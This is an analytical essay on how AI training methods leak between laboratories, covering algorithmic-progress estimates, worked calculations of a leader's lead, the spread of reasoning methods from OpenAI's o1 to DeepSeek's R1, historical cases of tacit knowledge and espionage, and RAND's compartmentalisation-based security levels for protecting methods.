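"Secret sauce" in this study includes good datasets and distillation from larger models as well as algorithmic insight. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written, and the regression counts only the compute used to train the small model. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of a Google language model that kept 97 per cent of the original's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. Some of Microsoft's 61-fold advantage is therefore probably compute that someone had already used to train a larger model. To reproduce that part, a rival that learned the recipe would still need a large model of its own or access to someone else's.

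### What company effects miss

Company effects measure differences between developers, so we can learn little from them about methods that all the leading companies already use. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all know a technique, it raises the scores of all three and creates no difference between them. But a foreign follower without the technique could still gain a great deal by hiring one person from any of the three.

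The study also credits compute with gains that depend on knowing how to use it. A developer that suddenly received 5,000 times as many chips would waste most of them if it didn't know how to train a model at that scale. All the leading developers had this knowledge, so the regression does not measure its contribution separately.

The regression gives each company a single fixed effect for the whole two and a half years. If OpenAI found a method in 2023 and its competitors learned it nine months later, the regression would attribute most of the benefit to shared progress or to individual models. But a lead in methods consists of short-lived advantages like this one. The model effects are large enough to hide many of them, since a developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times more efficiently than its models at the 10th.

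The sample contains only released models, so it doesn't cover methods a laboratory is still testing. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data do not include the compute a model uses while answering. Their main results therefore exclude the most important new training method of the period. When they added those models back, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute was still the largest factor.

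### How fast methods improve

Converting an advantage in methods into months requires knowing how quickly methods improve. The familiar estimate of a roughly threefold gain each year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a formula that takes a model's size, training data and date and predicts how well it guesses the next word. The date stands in for improvements in methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a gain of about 6.3 to 1.8 times a year. Like Mertens and colleagues, they found that compute had contributed more than methods, with larger models and datasets accounting for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement.

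That estimate covers pretraining only. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) made a later estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that includes some of the gains from post-training. They combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, then estimated how much ability increases with extra compute when the methods stay the same. Only three families of models, all Meta's, had enough data for the second step. The central estimate is a sixfold gain each year, but results from the three families range from no gain to a 50-fold gain.

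Other estimates are higher still. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that in 2025 Amodei guessed about fourfold a year. It also warns that estimates can agree closely while measuring different things, such as cheaper training and cheaper use.

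The ranges are wide because researchers rarely know how much compute a recent model used, and because benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Epoch AI acknowledges that the 2024 formula assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. This matters for leaks because an average for the whole field cannot show how far ahead the best laboratory is.

In a separate check, Mertens and colleagues estimated that shared progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last, or between three- and fourfold a year. Almost all of that gain had appeared by the middle period, and their regression found no further shared progress after it. This would be expected if laboratories had stopped sharing their best methods around the end of 2023, but the margins of error are wide enough to hide a doubling or more.

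Better data may also account for much of the progress these estimates attribute to better algorithms. *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and attributes more of the progress to the collections. One way developers now improve their data is to train separate models to predict which web pages are worth learning from. An employee can remember how her team chose the pages, though she can't memorise the resulting dataset.

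### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important methods help large developers much more than small ones. An annual rate of algorithmic progress does not capture this difference, because it implies that a better method helps everyone in the same proportion.

Researchers trained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions cut the compute needed by less than half, and all those tested cut it by less than 90 per cent combined. The transformer was the exception. It needed about an eighth of the compute of the LSTM, the architecture it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. The advantage grew with the size of the training run, and extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023 gives a figure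 of about 350-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla finding about model size account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else the researchers counted comes to a factor of only 2.6, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts to about 9 per cent a year.

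These totals rest on an extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues to roughly 100,000 times the compute used in the largest LSTM experiments. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic, and notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

If a method's benefit depends on computing power, a stolen method is worth less to a follower with few chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only as long as the developer has enough training compute to exploit them. A small laboratory that obtained a leading company's methods would then gain little until it bought more chips. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to huge clusters because their employers kept building them. A laboratory with fewer chips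 might find methods that work at its own scale if it looked for them.

The finding also makes the timing of a leak more important. The two big gains reached everyone through published papers. If a laboratory made a discovery as large as the transformer today, it would probably try to keep it secret, and losing that one secret could shrink its lead more than years of leaks about smaller improvements.

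### What a shared improvement does for each side

A method that spreads helps the follower, but the leader can still use it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the developer with the largest budget can reach capabilities that nobody had before.

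Suppose a leader with 100 units of compute and a follower with 10 both learn a method that triples efficiency. The follower now has the equivalent of 30 units and can train models it couldn't before. The leader has the equivalent of 300, so its tenfold lead from chips is unchanged.

A leak turns a private improvement into a shared one. If only the leader had the method, it would be 30 times ahead, so the leak cuts its lead by a factor of three. Pilz and colleagues begin by assuming that everyone gets each improvement immediately, then drop the assumption because leading companies have become reluctant to publish. They add that such improvements "now primarily spread through employees switching companies". They offer no data for this, but if they are right, job moves are the main reason a leader loses its private advantage in methods.

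The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute now improves the leader's results very little, and followers with smaller budgets can catch up. The leader keeps its advantage longer where results depend on beating an opponent. Pilz and colleagues give financial trading as an example, and cyber conflict may be similar.

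### A worked example

As an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast, suppose that each year methods improve threefold and the leader and the follower both increase their training compute fivefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year for each of them. Suppose also that the leader has ten times the follower's compute and that the follower's methods are 12 months out of date, which is longer than the few months by which the best open-weight models trail closed ones.

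The follower has a tenth of the compute and methods a third as efficient, so its effective compute is a thirtieth of the leader's. The lead is the time it needs to grow 30-fold:

lead in months = 12 × log(30) ÷ log(15) = 15.1

The tenfold compute advantage accounts for 10.2 of those months, and the lag in methods accounts for 4.9. A 12-month lag in methods is worth less than 12 months of lead because the follower's compute keeps growing while it catches up. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead in methods, which he compared to a cluster ten times as large, would be worth only about ten months here.

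Now suppose that a steady flow of researchers to the follower keeps the lag in methods down to three months. The lead falls to 11.4 months, so the leader has lost about a quarter of it. Methods matter more if they improve faster:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Months from tenfold compute | Months from a 12-month lag in methods | Total lead | Lead if the lag is 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
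| 3 times | 10.2 | 4.9 | 15.1 | 11.4 |
| 6 times | 8.1 | 6.3 | 14.4 | 9.7 |
| 10 times | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 8.8 |

The total lead hardly changes between the rows, but the share that leaks can remove does. If methods improve tenfold a year, the leader loses more than a third of its lead to leaks. In every row the leader keeps most of its lead because the follower still has fewer chips. A leader with no advantage in compute would lose three-quarters of its lead at any of these rates.

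The lead also depends on how fast effective compute grows. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively puts that growth at tenfold a year, and at that rate the tenfold advantage in chips gives a lead of exactly 12 months. Restricting the follower's chips would lengthen the lead, but would also make leaks shorten it by more. If the follower could only double its compute each year while methods improved threefold, the lead in the first example would be 22.8 months. Cutting the lag in methods to three months would then shorten the lead by 5.5 months instead of 3.7.

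A single leak does much less lasting damage than a steady flow. Suppose one researcher moves from the leader to the follower and brings the follower's methods to within three months of the leader's, and nobody else moves. The leader keeps inventing, and the follower falls a month further behind each month. After nine months the lag is back to 12 months, though the follower keeps any models it trained in the meantime.

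### Stolen weights in the same example

If the follower steals the weights of the leader's newest model, the gap for that model closes as soon as the follower can run it. But the theft doesn't improve the follower's own training, which is still 15.1 months behind. Six months later the leader can train a model with almost four times the effective compute of the stolen one, and the follower can't match it without another theft. After 15.1 months the follower can train a model as good as the one it stole, so the theft no longer gives it an advantage.

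So weight theft briefly removes the leader's whole lead, while a steady leak of methods removes part of it for as long as the leak continues.

The contrast is less sharp if the thief can learn from the stolen model or use it for AI research. If AI systems were already doing most of that research, as Dean's scenario assumes, the stolen model might speed up the thief's progress enough to keep the gap from reopening.

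### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that the follower can use a method fully on the day it hears about it, and that methods help in equal proportion at every scale. The results of Gundlach and colleagues contradict the second assumption. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute may get much less from the same idea, so the figures probably overstate its gain from a leak. They may understate the gain for a follower that is about to open a large new data centre.

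Progress in methods is also uneven. If a few discoveries supply most of it, a year of leaks might barely reduce the leader's advantage, while a single conversation the next year might eliminate the whole part of the lead that came from methods.

The calculation's most serious omission is any breakthrough that extra compute cannot replace. It treats every method as a multiplier on compute, which implies that a follower without the method can always catch up by waiting or buying more chips. Some methods do work roughly like that. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on certain science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new methods can also make qualitatively new capabilities possible. If the old methods could not produce such a capability at any scale, a follower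 could not catch up even with more chips than the leader. The lead would last until the follower discovered the method independently or hired someone who knew it.

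## How fast methods spread and whether the receiver can use them

Companies learned each other's secrets quickly long before language models existed. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms showing that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They usually had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year. Major innovations often took three years or more to develop, so rivals could hear about a project before it was half finished.

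Mansfield named several channels through which information spreads between firms, including job moves, informal contact between engineers, technical meetings, suppliers and reverse engineering. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains that engineers talk to competitors because much of the specialised know-how they need is unpublished, developing it themselves is slow and expensive, and the people most likely to have it work for firms making similar products.

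Firms take longer to build on a rival's work than to hear about it. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out*, the most common delay before other firms cited a piece of work was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

A firm can also catch up without a leak. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed about 650 research managers in American industry. On average, the managers rated independent research the most effective way to learn about a rival's new technology, ahead of hiring the rival's research staff.

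Two later studies used patent citations to see whether firms that hired an inventor from another employer drew on her earlier work. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) estimated that hiring an inventor increased a firm's use of her earlier patents by about 219 per cent. Almost half of the increase came from the recruit using her own ideas, and her share shrank little over time. Much of the knowledge therefore stayed with her, and a firm that lost her might lose a good part of what it had gained.

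In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Song, Almeida and Wu studied engineers who left American companies for foreign ones. The new employers learned more when the engineer's expertise differed from their own and when they were less committed to their existing technology. But the study relied on patents, which record only what firms choose to disclose, and AI laboratories keep many of their most valuable methods unpatented and unpublished.

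### How far behind the followers are

Nobody has repeated Mansfield's survey for AI laboratories. Researchers can measure how long followers take to match a leader's models, but this differs from what Mansfield measured because it includes the time needed to build a model.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For example, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

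The average gap in scores was eight points, which could also support a longer estimate. Epoch AI likens it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI reports that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an eight-point gain takes about seven months. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

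Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the gap between countries is measured separately because some Chinese models are closed. Epoch AI reported that the gap for Chinese models has averaged seven months since 2023, but it has ranged from four months to 14.

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag by half a year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, but only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report (CAISI, 2026). On a public set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44 and 78 per cent.

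Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, and the questions sometimes end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the lag, because the outside companies that host the models for these tests may run them badly.

A gap in percentage points is even harder to convert into time. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence called this a record low gap of 3 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Near the top of a test, a few points may represent two months of work or a year.

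The most recent estimate is among the longest. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented American chips and American companies were making distillation harder. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but was ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

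Most estimates of the lead for 2026 on broad sets of tests run from four to nine months. All of them measure from the date the leader releases a model, so a laboratory that keeps a method to itself for a year before releasing anything has a longer lead in methods than these figures suggest.

### From Q* to R1

Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning is the best-documented recent case of a major method reaching a Chinese company. In November 2023, Reuters and The Information reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024, Reuters reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry and resembled a method Stanford researchers had published in 2022.

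OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said the model's results improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after the o1 preview, and the full R1 after just over four months, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek's paper, later published in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), explains how the company trained R1.

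DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by giving an existing language model problems with answers that a computer could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and a simple program rewarded the correct ones. The training then made answers more or less likely according to how they compared with the rest of the group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

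Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are correct, each earning a reward of 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Older methods needed a second large network to estimate how well the model should be doing, and the group average replaces that network. R1-Zero's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent during training.

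R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, so DeepSeek used a longer recipe for the final model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* divides it into four stages. DeepSeek first trained the model on worked examples, then used large-scale reinforcement learning. Next, it selected good answers for further training, about three-quarters of them on reasoning problems. The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning that also covered general helpfulness.

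The preprint also described two approaches that had not worked for DeepSeek, including rewarding each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. To learn about failures like these, a competitor would normally have to hire someone.

### Where the catching-up came from

OpenAI's release of o1 probably did more than any leak to speed up its competitors. Q* had existed for at least ten months by then, and none of the main competitors had released a comparable model. Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Anthropic all released one within about five months of the o1 preview. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 came out at about the same time as DeepSeek's R1, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* discusses them together as products of different reinforcement-learning techniques.

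If the method had spread mainly through researchers changing jobs, OpenAI's neighbours in San Francisco should have had it first. Yet Anthropic, which has hired many people from OpenAI, released its first reasoning model in February 2025, a month after R1. Release dates don't show exactly when a company had the method, because it may have had a working model for months before releasing it. A company that had heard about Q* through a leak might also have waited to see whether customers wanted a model like o1.

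DeepSeek had also published its own group-comparison technique in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, seven months before the o1 preview. When OpenAI showed that the approach was worth a large investment, DeepSeek already had a suitable method and people who knew how to use it. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes R1 as the work of a laboratory that changed direction extremely quickly and beat many American companies.

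The public evidence does not show that DeepSeek received a leak from OpenAI. Buck Shlegeris reported hearsay that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the work, which suggests that the secret had leaked less than OpenAI expected. That would encourage supporters of secrecy, since the method stayed fairly private for months although people in the field often talk about their work.

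Distillation is harder to rule out. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) recounts press reports from January 2025 suggesting that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that it had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI, though its base model had been trained on web pages that may have contained AI-written text. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning, which would have made copying less useful.

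DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47 per cent on the mathematics competition after large-scale reinforcement learning, and about 73 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it on R1's outputs. A developer with a small model may gain more from a leader's answers than from its training method, but it has to collect new answers each time the leader improves.

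American accusations of distillation have grown since R1. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it in February 2026, and in September the FBI and two other US agencies said Chinese developers had deliberately extracted capabilities from American models. The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first* describes research into whether outsiders could recover the hidden reasoning of American models. Some behaviour of Kimi and Z.ai's GLM models was consistent with training on such reasoning, but one of the researchers, Joachim Schaeffer, stressed that they had no proof.

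In Interconnects' view, distillation contributed relatively little to Kimi K3, but K3 was uneven in a way that distillation could explain. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason. American models usually refuse to write attack code for the public, so a developer that relied on their answers would have fewer examples of it to copy.

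The size of the gap cannot show how much each route contributed. A follower could be six months behind because it recruits the leader's researchers, copies the leader's outputs, or has good researchers of its own who wait to see what works.

Differences in computing power also complicate the comparison. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the training compute should be about ten months behind. Chinese companies are usually closer than that. They may have better methods than the leaders or make up the difference through distillation. Or the gap in training compute may be smaller than the gap in spending, since Anthropic also uses its chips to serve customers.

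A widening gap in 2027 would not settle the question either. American companies have tightened their defences against distillation at the same time as the US government has restricted rented chips, so the effects of the two will be hard to separate.

### Methods that travel from China

Published methods now also move from Chinese companies to American ones. After DeepSeek published R1, researchers everywhere could use its recipe. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025.

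The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers* describes a popular Stanford course on reinforcement learning in which its student writers could use only Alibaba's Qwen models for their final projects. A researcher at a leading American laboratory told them that many of the exciting new papers on RLHF came from China. At ICLR, a major AI conference, American papers outnumbered Chinese ones five to one in 2021, but by 2025 the numbers were almost equal. The researcher is anonymous and paper counts are a crude measure of useful ideas, but the direction of the change is clear.

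When Chinese companies publish their methods, they also help the leading American companies, which can read the papers while keeping their own discoveries secret. Outsiders can't tell how much this helps, because those American companies rarely disclose whose methods they use.

Chinese companies also learn from one another. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports a view that other Chinese laboratories keep up because DeepSeek gives away a strong base model, which they improve through post-training. If that is right, an American method that reached DeepSeek could soon benefit a dozen other companies. If DeepSeek published the method, the other American laboratories would have it too.

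The Stanford Review also describes knowledge that spreads through people and isn't recorded in papers. Many leading Chinese researchers earned their doctorates at American universities or trained at Microsoft's research laboratory in China. They brought home a practical sense of how to do research, such as which problems to choose and when to give up on one.

### When a written description is not enough

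In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied this kind of skill by following British scientists who were trying to build a new type of laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA laser, which produces pulses of infrared light using carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure, and published papers about it. Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) describes the British scientists' attempts.

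None of the scientists he studied built a working laser from published information alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had built one. Talking to a well-informed intermediary who had never built the laser was not enough, and some people failed even after direct contact with a successful builder.

The builders often did not know which details mattered. The wires between certain parts had to be short, for example, but a circuit diagram does not show how long a wire should be. A scientist could copy a working laser correctly without realising that it worked partly because its wires were short, so he could not have mentioned this in a paper or told a colleague.

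Collins later found a longer delay in measuring how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, a property that matters for detecting gravitational waves. Russian physicists had published exceptionally good results, but Western groups took about 20 years to reproduce them, partly because they were not sure the results were right. A group in Glasgow succeeded after scientists from Glasgow and Moscow had worked in each other's laboratories.

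Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers they interviewed at the American weapons laboratories said that newcomers took years to learn the craft from experienced colleagues and test results. Computer models left out so much that designers needed judgement to know when to trust them. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for a generation, much of the skill would disappear and a later programme would have to reinvent it.

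They also pointed out that most later countries took longer than the United States to build their first bomb, even though they knew that a bomb was possible and had far more information about it. Britain had sent scientists to work at Los Alamos during the war, but its first test came more than five years after it decided, in January 1947, to build a bomb. This is weaker evidence than the laser study, because the later programmes usually had less money and fewer people than the Manhattan Project, and some were short of nuclear material.

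### What espionage did for the first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States used two against Japan. Its scientists copied the American plutonium design using detailed information from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos.

The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years on its atomic bomb. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress had estimated that it saved at least 18 months. On Holloway's estimate, the Soviet programme would otherwise have taken five to six years from August 1945, so the stolen information cut that time by a fifth to a third.

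Even with the information, the Soviet Union was short of uranium and had to build reactors and factories before it could make plutonium. Its scientists also had to check what the spies had sent, partly because the secret police feared deliberate deception. The checking took up some of the time the information might have saved, but also gave the scientists a thorough understanding of the design.

The Soviet case corrects Collins's by showing that documents can save years for a receiver that already has excellent scientists and a large programme. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design, so its scientists could clearly do more than copy.

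### An engineer's move from TSMC to Samsung

Liang Mong-song carried knowledge from TSMC to Samsung in person. He spent 17 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's most advanced chips, and was one of its leading research managers. He left in 2009, took a post at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and formally joined Samsung in 2011.

TSMC sued Liang. An expert analysis it commissioned found that successive generations of Samsung's chips had become more similar to TSMC's. In early 2015 Samsung began mass production of chips with a new three-dimensional transistor, several months before TSMC sold its equivalent. Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year.

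TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, argued that Liang could help Samsung without revealing any secret. When Samsung's engineers were choosing between technical directions, he could tell them not to bother with one of them. No document would have done this as well, because a useful warning had to come from someone who understood both TSMC's failures and the choice Samsung faced.

In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, which began mass production of a similar generation of chips about two years later. Two companies therefore made rapid progress after he arrived, which is better evidence of his value than one would be. He was not the only cause, because both companies had thousands of other engineers and spent heavily on equipment, and Samsung had also hired other people from TSMC.

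### Why recruitment can transfer more than documents

Tacit knowledge slows leaks through documents more than leaks through people, so recruitment is the more effective way to acquire any method that is hard to carry out. A recruit can also answer questions for years, including about problems that arose after she left her old laboratory.

Hiring one researcher may not be enough for a follower to use the leader's methods. A large training run requires people who understand the data, the chips, the network connecting the chips and the training method, and few researchers have worked on all of these. The follower might need to hire part of a team, which is more expensive and easier for the leader to notice.

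AI methods probably depend less on tacit knowledge than lasers or bombs do. A laser builder has to reproduce a physical object, while a programmer can copy code exactly and test a change within hours. Less than a week after DeepSeek published its R1 paper, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues reproduced the basic effect in a small model that played a number game. They spent less than $30 on computing and needed no visit from anyone at DeepSeek.

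However, training a small model to play a number game is far easier than training R1. At full scale, a mistake can waste weeks on thousands of chips, so a team can't learn by trying everything. This makes someone who has already seen a large run fail much more useful than they would be at small scale. The companies closest to the American leaders train large models of their own, so they already have people with that experience. They can make good use of a short written description that would be almost useless to a newcomer.

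## What it takes to keep methods secret inside a laboratory

A laboratory can limit how much each researcher learns, though it can't encrypt what they know. The five insight security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026 rely mainly on this kind of compartmentalisation. Each level adds measures to the one below, and all assume that the company already protects its weights. A company can choose different levels of security for its methods and its weights. For example, a company that thinks thieves mostly want its weights might protect them against an ordinary state operation, but protect its methods only against a competent criminal.

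RAND illustrates the levels of compartmentalisation with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who helps choose training data at a leading company. Another team has found a recipe for training equally good models with much less computing power, and Chen needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data. With no compartmentalisation, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves a copy on her laptop.

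### A researcher's day at each level

At ISL1, Chen would hardly notice the security. She signs a non-disclosure agreement that covers training methods, logs in with a second proof of identity, and works on a computer with security software that monitors for intruders. She can still open the other team's files and read the full recipe, as can every other employee and any thief who takes over an employee's account.

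Need-to-know sharing begins at ISL2. Chen can't open the other team's files, so she asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader. The leader sends her a summary of how the recipe performs on different data. This depends on managers' judgement rather than a formal system. Chen also takes security training and isn't allowed to send sensitive details by text message or personal email. If she resigns, the company cancels her access, collects her devices, asks her to confirm that she has returned or deleted any company data in her personal accounts, and reminds her of what she signed. RAND considers the first two levels cheap.

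ISL3 replaces the informal arrangement with formal compartments. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of the people allowed in and its own non-disclosure agreement. Chen works in SUMMIT and the recipe belongs to ALPINE, so someone cleared for ALPINE writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The company's systems log the transfer, and they raise an alert because nothing has passed between the two compartments before.

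Monitoring for insider threats also starts at this level. Software records what Chen normally does and flags sudden changes, such as a jump in the number of files she opens. She can't do research on her own laptop, plug in a memory stick or leave notes on her desk, and security staff sometimes check her workspace. RAND thinks a company could do all this and still look like an ordinary company, since defence contractors already work similarly.

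At ISL4 the rules extend into Chen's private life. She needs approval for foreign travel and has to report any relationship that could expose her to pressure. Reviewers check her papers, blog posts and social media profiles if they might touch on sensitive work. She can work remotely only from a few approved places. She must leave her phone outside the secure area and may have her bag searched on the way out. She also has to take holidays, so that whoever covers for her might notice something wrong.

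Two people in ALPINE now have to approve Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies her. The mark would help trace a leaked document, but it would be lost if she told a friend the contents. RAND also suggests giving people slightly different versions of a recipe. An altered setting could still identify the source if someone leaked the recipe from memory, but it might waste computing power if a colleague used it by mistake.

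At ISL5, Chen needs a government security clearance or an equivalent, and her employer would not routinely share the most sensitive methods with foreign staff. She can work on them only in a secure building, and may have to live on or next to the site. Nobody can belong to two of the top compartments at once. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE, so an administrator passes on her request. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a storage device to a handover point. A foreign intelligence service that recruited Chen would learn about SUMMIT, but would have to recruit someone else to learn about ALPINE.

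These restrictions could make the company miss discoveries as well as slow it down. Chen might have seen from the full recipe why it fails on one kind of data, but she is unlikely to work that out from a summary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes the ban on belonging to two top compartments particularly hard to apply.

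Arranging the buildings and clearances for ISL5 can take years and may involve government help, so RAND advises companies that may need them to start planning now. Many of today's methods will be out of date before such a building opens. A company therefore has to commit the money before it knows which discoveries the building will protect.

### What the experts could not settle

RAND's experts agreed that protecting methods requires elaborate compartmentalisation, and largely agreed on what belongs in the first two levels of security. They disagreed about advanced physical defences, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted these were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential for defending against states. The intelligence experts may know of attacks the others have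 never seen, or each group may favour the defences it knows best.

Measures that would damage productivity were also very controversial. Experts on both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would disrupt work. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption, which depends on how valuable the methods are.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the security a company would probably need to protect a given method from a given attacker. They don't judge which methods deserve protection, which they say depends on matters outside their study, including how much harm a method could enable and how soon someone else would find it. They also note that publishing some methods could be beneficial. Leaving that judgment out is sensible for a security guide, but someone relying on a lead needs to know how many months of that lead ISL4 would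 save.

The earlier worked example, in which a steady leak of methods shortened the leader's lead by 3.7 months, gives a rough idea of when strict security is worthwhile. Suppose security stopped the leak but made the leader's methods improve 10 per cent more slowly, while its computing power grew as before. The leader would lose about half a month of its lead each year, so the security would be worth having for more than seven years. If security instead halved the rate of improvement, the lead lost to the slowdown would exceed the lead saved after about a year and a half. Nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown that would show which case is closer to the truth.

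### Someone who has already left

None of the five levels does much about a researcher who has already left. RAND suggests non-disclosure agreements, exit procedures and reminders of the consequences of sharing secrets. At ISL5, someone moving between two top compartments of the same company may face a cooling-off period, but the levels include none for someone moving to a competitor. This is partly because RAND deliberately covers only measures that a company can take internally.

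Formal compartments help honest people who leave. Someone who signed an agreement naming the ALPINE compartment at least knows not to discuss anything she learned in it.

Compartments also reduce how much each person can take with her. They don't prevent somebody from leaving each compartment, however. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of joining a competitor, the chance that at least one does is:

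chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

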